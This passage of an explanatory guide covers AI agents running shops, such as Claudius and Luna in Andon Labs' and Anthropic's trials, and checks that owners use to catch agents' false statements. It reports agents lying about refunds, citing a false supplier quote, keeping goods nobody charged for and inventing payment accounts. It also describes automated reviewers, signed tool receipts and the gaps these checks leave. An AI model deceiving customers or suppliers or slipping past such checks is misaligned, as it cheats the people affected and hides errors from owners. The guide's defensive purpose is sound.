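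Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge AI ethicist quoted by Tangermann, says that models used to be in a "slightly dreamy, confused state" but now have a good grasp of their situation. That makes deliberate deceit more plausible in a recent model than in the older one that promised to wear a blazer. But recent models still misremember prices, so a model's age isn't enough to establish whether a false statement was a lie.

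The narrow use is better for anyone who has to act on a report. An owner learns more from "the agent quoted $1.00 thirteen steps after paying $1.35" than from "the agent lied" or "the agent hallucinated", and both sides of the dispute can accept the first description.

### Why the cause matters for the remedy

A customer who does not get a promised $3.50 refund loses the same amount whether the agent forgot the promise, invented a payment or decided to keep the money. The shop owes the refund in each case, and the owner should pay it before working out the cause.

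How to prevent the next loss depends on the cause. If the agent lacked a fact, the owner can show it the fact or have a program supply it. That won't stop an agent like Opus 5.5, which already had the true prices and used them to calculate the false ones. Better records could make its false quotes more convincing.

Some remedies for one problem make another worse. A reminder about profit helped the office agents resist demands for discounts, but it could encourage an agent that withholds refunds to keep doing so, because that agent already puts profit ahead of what it owes. It needs limits on how it may earn money. TechRepublic recommends writing these into the agent's instructions, including bans on making false claims to suppliers and refusing valid refunds. It cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested.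 The benchmark tested coercion, so the result may not carry over to lying.

Instructions are also less reliable if the agent can gain by ignoring them and nobody follows up. In the Arena, agents could report misconduct to management by email, but they always got the same automatic reply and nothing happened.

Training can also affect whether a model lies. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8, unlike Opus 4.6 and 4.7, did not lie about paying refunds, although it still fixed prices. It also earned less than they did. Anthropic had removed a part of the training meant to develop business skills, which Andon Labs thinks had contributed to the earlier models' dishonesty and profits.

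Shop owners can't retrain a commercial model, but they can choose a different one, and an honest model need not be less profitable. Andon Labs says GPT-6 Astra, which led its September 2026 comparison, never lied. Owners can't judge a model's honesty by its maker alone, because GPT-6 Sol, from the same company, cited a false competing quote to one supplier and kept goods nobody had charged it for.

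## Checking what the agent says against the shop's records

An owner can catch an agent's false statement about money, stock or an order by comparing it with a record that the agent did not write. The owner does not first have to work out whether the statement was a mistake, an invention or a lie. The table lists six checks in the order a small shop could set them up. The later checks depend on the earlier ones. For example, an owner needs the correct bank balance to decide whether to approve a purchase.

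| Check | Main cost | Failures it catches |
|---|---|---|
| A program fills in account numbers and balances | Programming at the start | Invented payment accounts, wrong balances |
| The agent must look up an order before writing about it | An extra tool call per answer | Guessed delivery dates and order statuses |
| Every note carries its source and date | Longer notes, and some refused ones | Invented or outdated facts in the notes |
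| Someone matches order, delivery and invoice | Staff time to count each delivery | Short or duplicate deliveries, wrong prices, goods marked as bought that nobody ordered |
| A program and a person reconcile cash and stock daily | A physical count, and time to explain differences | Payments that never arrived, unrecorded spending, missing stock |
| A person approves purchases | Delay and attention | Absurd, fraudulent or unaffordable orders |

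### Figures the model should not write

Payment links and locked fields keep the model from writing account details itself. A program can supply bank balances and order numbers in the same way.

The program can also block names that have no source. *AgentLTL* (2026), a system for checking whether agents follow procedures, can enforce a rule that every named thing in the agent's final answer must appear in an earlier tool result. In Claudius's shop, this rule would probably have stopped the invented Venmo account and Sarah. But if the agent reads its notes through a tool, an invented account in the notes will come back as a tool result and pass the check, so the program should not accept the notes as a source.

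*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar check for tools. A program rejects any call to a tool that is not on the agent's registered list, or that has the wrong kind of inputs. The check is easy to add because every agent already has such a list and the model needs no retraining. It would not have exposed GPT-5's imaginary purchasing script, because in the published exchange the agent only talked about the script and never tried to call it. Catching that would require comparing what the agent writes about its tools with the same list.

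### Looking up an order before answering

When a customer asks about an order, the program can block the agent's reply unless the agent has looked up that order since the question arrived. The agent could still look up the right delivery date and write a different one, so two systems from 2026 also compare the reply with what the tools returned.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a method in which the program writes a receipt for every tool call, recording which tool ran and what it returned, including counts, names and prices. The program signs each receipt with a secret key that the model is never given, so the model can't forge one. If a search found three orders and the reply mentions five, comparing the reply with the receipt immediately reveals the mismatch.

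In a test of 1,800 replies, a third of them free of errors, the system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. The check took less than 15 milliseconds per reply. However, Basu created the errors by editing correct replies, such as by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". Errors that agents make themselves may be vaguer and harder to catch.

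*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) tested a similar system on replies that two openly available models wrote after real tool calls, many of them deliberately made to fail. The system caught 25 of the 26 replies that claimed something the receipts did not support, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 sound replies. Its overall accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 93.2% on 250 prepared cases, so an owner should test such a checker on the shop's own messages before relying on it.

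Suppose an agent sends 100 messages a day about its actions, and four are false. At Maxwell's rates, the checker would stop nearly all four, along with about 37 true ones. A person who had to review 41 messages to find four errors would probably soon start approving them unread. It would be better to send a flagged message back to the agent first, with an instruction to look the fact up again, and to involve a person only if the second attempt also fails. The system can write this instruction itself.

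A receipt proves only what the tool returned. A receipt from Claudius's email tool, which could not send real email, might have confirmed a message that no wholesaler received. Receipts also don't cover anything the agent does outside the monitored tools. When another agent has done the research and left no receipts, Basu's system opens each web address again to see whether it exists. This takes 200 to 500 milliseconds and caught 78.4% of invented addresses, so it is a reasonable check on links to new suppliers.

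### Notes with a source and a date

If Vendo, the agent buying conference supplies for *Fortune*, had been required to enter a supplier's confirmation number with each note, it would have had none for the goods it had not ordered. Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg that the agent handles one task well but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once, so the requirement matters most on the busiest days.

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, describes agents that assume their memory is accurate without checking it, and then act on outdated or invented entries. *HaluMem* (2025) separately tests how memory systems store facts, update them and use them to answer questions. It covers about 15,000 facts and more than 3,400 questions, and finds that errors build up from one stage to the next. Errors are therefore easiest to stop when the agent first writes the note.

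Maxwell's system saves something as a fact only if it comes with a valid signature from an approved source, which the model's own prose can't get. In the test, the system blocked all 100 unauthorised entries, half of them model prose and half with forged signatures, and accepted all 200 authorised ones. This perfect score is less impressive than it would be for a model, because ordinary code was applying a fixed rule. It also doesn't show that the accepted facts were true, or that an agent would read them at the right time.

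This rule would have kept Claudius's imaginary meeting with Anthropic security out of its stored facts. It would also keep out plans and hunches, which the agent still needs to write down. A shop can give the agent a second notebook for those, as long as the program never treats its contents as facts.

The agent can use the date to decide when to check again. A wholesale price that was right when the agent saved it in March may be wrong by June.

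An agent may also find the same supplier on three websites that all copied a single listing. Maxwell's system groups pages with nearly identical wording and counts each group as one source. It recognised every copy with edits of about 15%, but only 40% of groups when the edits reached about 30%, and none after heavier rewriting. For a large first order, it is still worth phoning the supplier.

### Matching the order, the delivery and the invoice

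In what accountants call a three-way match, the shop compares the items and prices on its order with its count of what arrived and the supplier's invoice. It closes the order only when all three agree. If the shop had to pay in advance, it can no longer withhold the money, but the open order still shows that it is waiting for goods.

The match depends on staff having time to count. Slashdot quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* article in which a clerk at Andon Market sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back, because doing so would leave the sales floor unattended. An unanswered request should leave the order open. If the agent fills in the expected quantity instead, the match will always succeed, so it can't detect errors.

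Photos are a poor substitute for a physical count because the agent can misread them. According to the same article, in photos of the shop floor Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked the clerk to pick it up.

### Reconciling one invented day

In a made-up example, a shop starts the day with $500 in the bank and 54 cans on the shelf. It sells 30 cans at $2.50 each, pays a daily fee of $2 and pays a supplier $40 for 24 more cans, which are still in transit that evening. The bank balance is then $533, but the agent writes $640 in its note.

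| Line | Agent's note | Bank statement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening cash | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| 30 cans at $2.50 | +$75 | +$75 | $0 |
| Special orders | +$67 | none | $67 |
| Daily fee | −$2 | −$2 | $0 |
| Supplier payment | none | −$40 | $40 |
| Closing cash | $640 | $533 | $107 |

Customers sent the $67 to an account the shop does not own. They wrote that they had paid, and the agent recorded the payments as received. The bank statement alone can't show whether the $67 is late or went to the wrong account, so the owner compares the account in the agent's sent messages with the shop's registered account. The customers followed the shop's instructions, so the shop should send the goods or return the money. If it refunds them all and recovers nothing, its cash will fall to $466.

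The $40 is the supplier payment, which the agent forgot to record. *FinMaster* (2025), a test of models on financial work, lists similar errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind Claudius in phase one, missed a bank transfer when calculating cash. DeepSeek-V3 instead added interest payable that did not exist.

The stock count is wrong too. The note lists 48 cans, but a person finds 24 on the shelf. The agent included 24 cans from the supplier's order that were still in transit, and it never recorded the payment for them. If a customer asks for 40 cans the next morning, the agent will promise more than the shop has.

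The reconciliation goes line by line because comparing only the totals would have shown that something was wrong, but not what. Comparing totals can also miss errors that cancel out. If the agent had recorded every special order correctly but left out both the $40 payment and $40 of can sales, its note would have shown exactly $533.

Giving the agent the correct bank balance would not have been enough either. It would have known that the shop had $533, but customers were still waiting for $67 worth of goods. The owner also needs a list of orders that customers say they have paid for.

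An ordinary program can match most of the lines, and a person can then count the cans and look into the remaining lines. Requiring the agent to choose an explanation for each difference from a fixed list that includes "unexplained" gives it an alternative to making one up. Tumpati and colleagues use 23 such codes for contradictions between business documents, but a small shop would need far fewer.

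Checking every day limits losses. If customers kept sending $67 a day to the wrong account, a weekly check might not find the problem until they had lost $469. The same comparison catches spending by human employees. According to the SFGate article quoted by Slashdot, the employee whom Luna dismissed had charged snacks to the store's credit card.

### Having a person approve purchases

Human approval is slow, but it catches orders that are wrong for reasons the shop's records wouldn't show. In the office shops, it stopped the $5 MacBooks and the email to MIT about licensing algorithms. Andon Labs said in August 2025 that it would keep a human in the loop for high-stakes tool calls until it was certain that the models and its controls could withstand such tricks.

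The request should show the approver the item and its price, the current balance, the orders already open, the source of the quote and, for a special order, the customer's payment. Without these details, the approver has to rely on the agent's word.

Accounts differ on how much human approval Luna's purchases get. Luna's spring post for Andon Market described orders that no human had approved first, but the SFGate reporter who visited later wrote that Luna still needed people to "rubber stamp" its decisions. The arrangement may have changed, or one of the accounts may be wrong. A log of approvals would settle the question and show how often anyone refused.

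An agent can commit a shop to spending money before it buys anything. In phase two of Project Vend, an employee reported seeing people take items from the fridge without paying. According to Anthropic, Claudius asked which items were missing so it could message the thieves, whom nobody had identified. It then offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A stock count would have shown whether anything was missing. The job offer needed the same approval as a purchase, as do refunds and store credits above a small amount.

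### Results from phase two of Project Vend

The best evidence that such checks help in a real shop comes from phase two. Claudius got several of them at once, including order records, visible purchase costs and a tool for setting reminders, while a human still made every purchase. Anthropic counts required procedures, such as the price and delivery checks, "among the most impactful changes".

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of the shop's weekly results, which shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and a profit every week from October. Some products still lost money, including hats with the shop's own brand, which sold at a loss of about 50% each. Anthropic was not entirely sure why they were so cheap.

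Anthropic compares the procedures to an institution's memory, which keeps employees from repeating common mistakes. The procedures may suit an agent particularly well, because an agent that has forgotten last month's underpriced order will still look up today's cost if the instruction to do so is always in its context.

The chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, was much less useful. Anthropic introduced it partly to stop Claudius from giving away so much. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, so an owner who tracked only these figures would have thought Cash was a success. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the whole price, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. Cash turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

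Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and, as Anthropic notes, had many of the same blind spots. Both agents were ready to go ahead with the illegal onion contract until an employee stepped in. An approval step adds little if the approver tends to make the same mistakes as the agent requesting approval. A fixed refund limit in the payment software would have been less flexible than Cash, but a customer couldn't have changed it by persuasion.

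A third agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, did better. Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had a separate job, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drinks.

The new systems did not stop Claudius from accepting claims that no record supported. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee told it that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name that a colleague, Mihir, had suggested. Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", it announced that Mihir himself was now the chief executive, and Anthropic had to step in. A list of votes, one per employee, would have prevented the first error.

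No one can tell how much of the improvement came from the procedures, because Anthropic also changed the models, tools and prompts during the same months and opened machines in new places. Employees also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, just before the run of profitable weeks began, so the newer model could account for some of the improvement. Running two copies of the same simulated shop, one with the required price check and one without, would separate the check's effect from these other causes.

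Profit is also an indirect measure of truthfulness. Better prices and fewer discounts could have made the shop profitable even if the agent kept inventing facts at the same rate.

### Automated reviewers

In 2025 Andon Labs could read almost every customer conversation by hand, but not all the agents' other output, such as their reasoning, tool calls and messages to each other. It uses models to check for obvious misconduct as it happens. These models read messages in short, overlapping windows, so related messages are less likely to be separated.

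A short window is often enough to spot a threat or a plainly harmful request, but not to check a fact. On the invented day, a reviewer might see the agent thank a customer for a payment, but it would have no reason to object without the bank statement or the earlier message with the wrong account.

For its later reviews, Andon Labs exports longer histories in large overlapping pieces and has a reasoning model search each piece for misbehaviour. These reviews can connect a promise with what happened weeks later, but by then the customer may already have lost money. Even a complete history contains only what the agent wrote and what its tools returned, so it won't include the true bank balance if the agent never checked it.

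Giving the reviewer access to the bank account and the order list would solve part of this problem, but a program can check plain figures against those records more reliably and with less computation. Models are more useful for reviewing things that have no matching record, such as a customer pushing the agent towards a bad deal. Cash shared the agent's blind spots, and a reviewer built on a different model from the agent's would be less likely to do so.

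### Pion, a platform for other owners

These checks became relevant to more people in September 2026, when Andon Labs announced that it was opening the platform behind its shops to other businesses. According to the company's description, quoted on Slashdot, its agent Pion is designed to run any company "fully autonomously" and has access to email, phone, banking, a browser and secure computing environments. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list.

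technews (2026), in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, a Japanese summary of the company's announcement, reports that Andon Labs wants to see agents tried in many more kinds of business than it could run itself. The company considers the best models able to run a vending machine at a profit since the end of 2025, while its shop and café still lose money because of rent and wages. It also acknowledges that large numbers of unattended businesses would increase the risk of accidents, and argues that strong automated monitoring has to come first.

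Banking access is a notable difference from phase two of Project Vend. Neither account of Pion mentions whether a person has to approve payments. Other owners will probably also get less help from Andon Labs' staff than Anthropic did. An owner who connects a bank account to such an agent should start with a low spending limit, set at the bank so that the agent can't change it.
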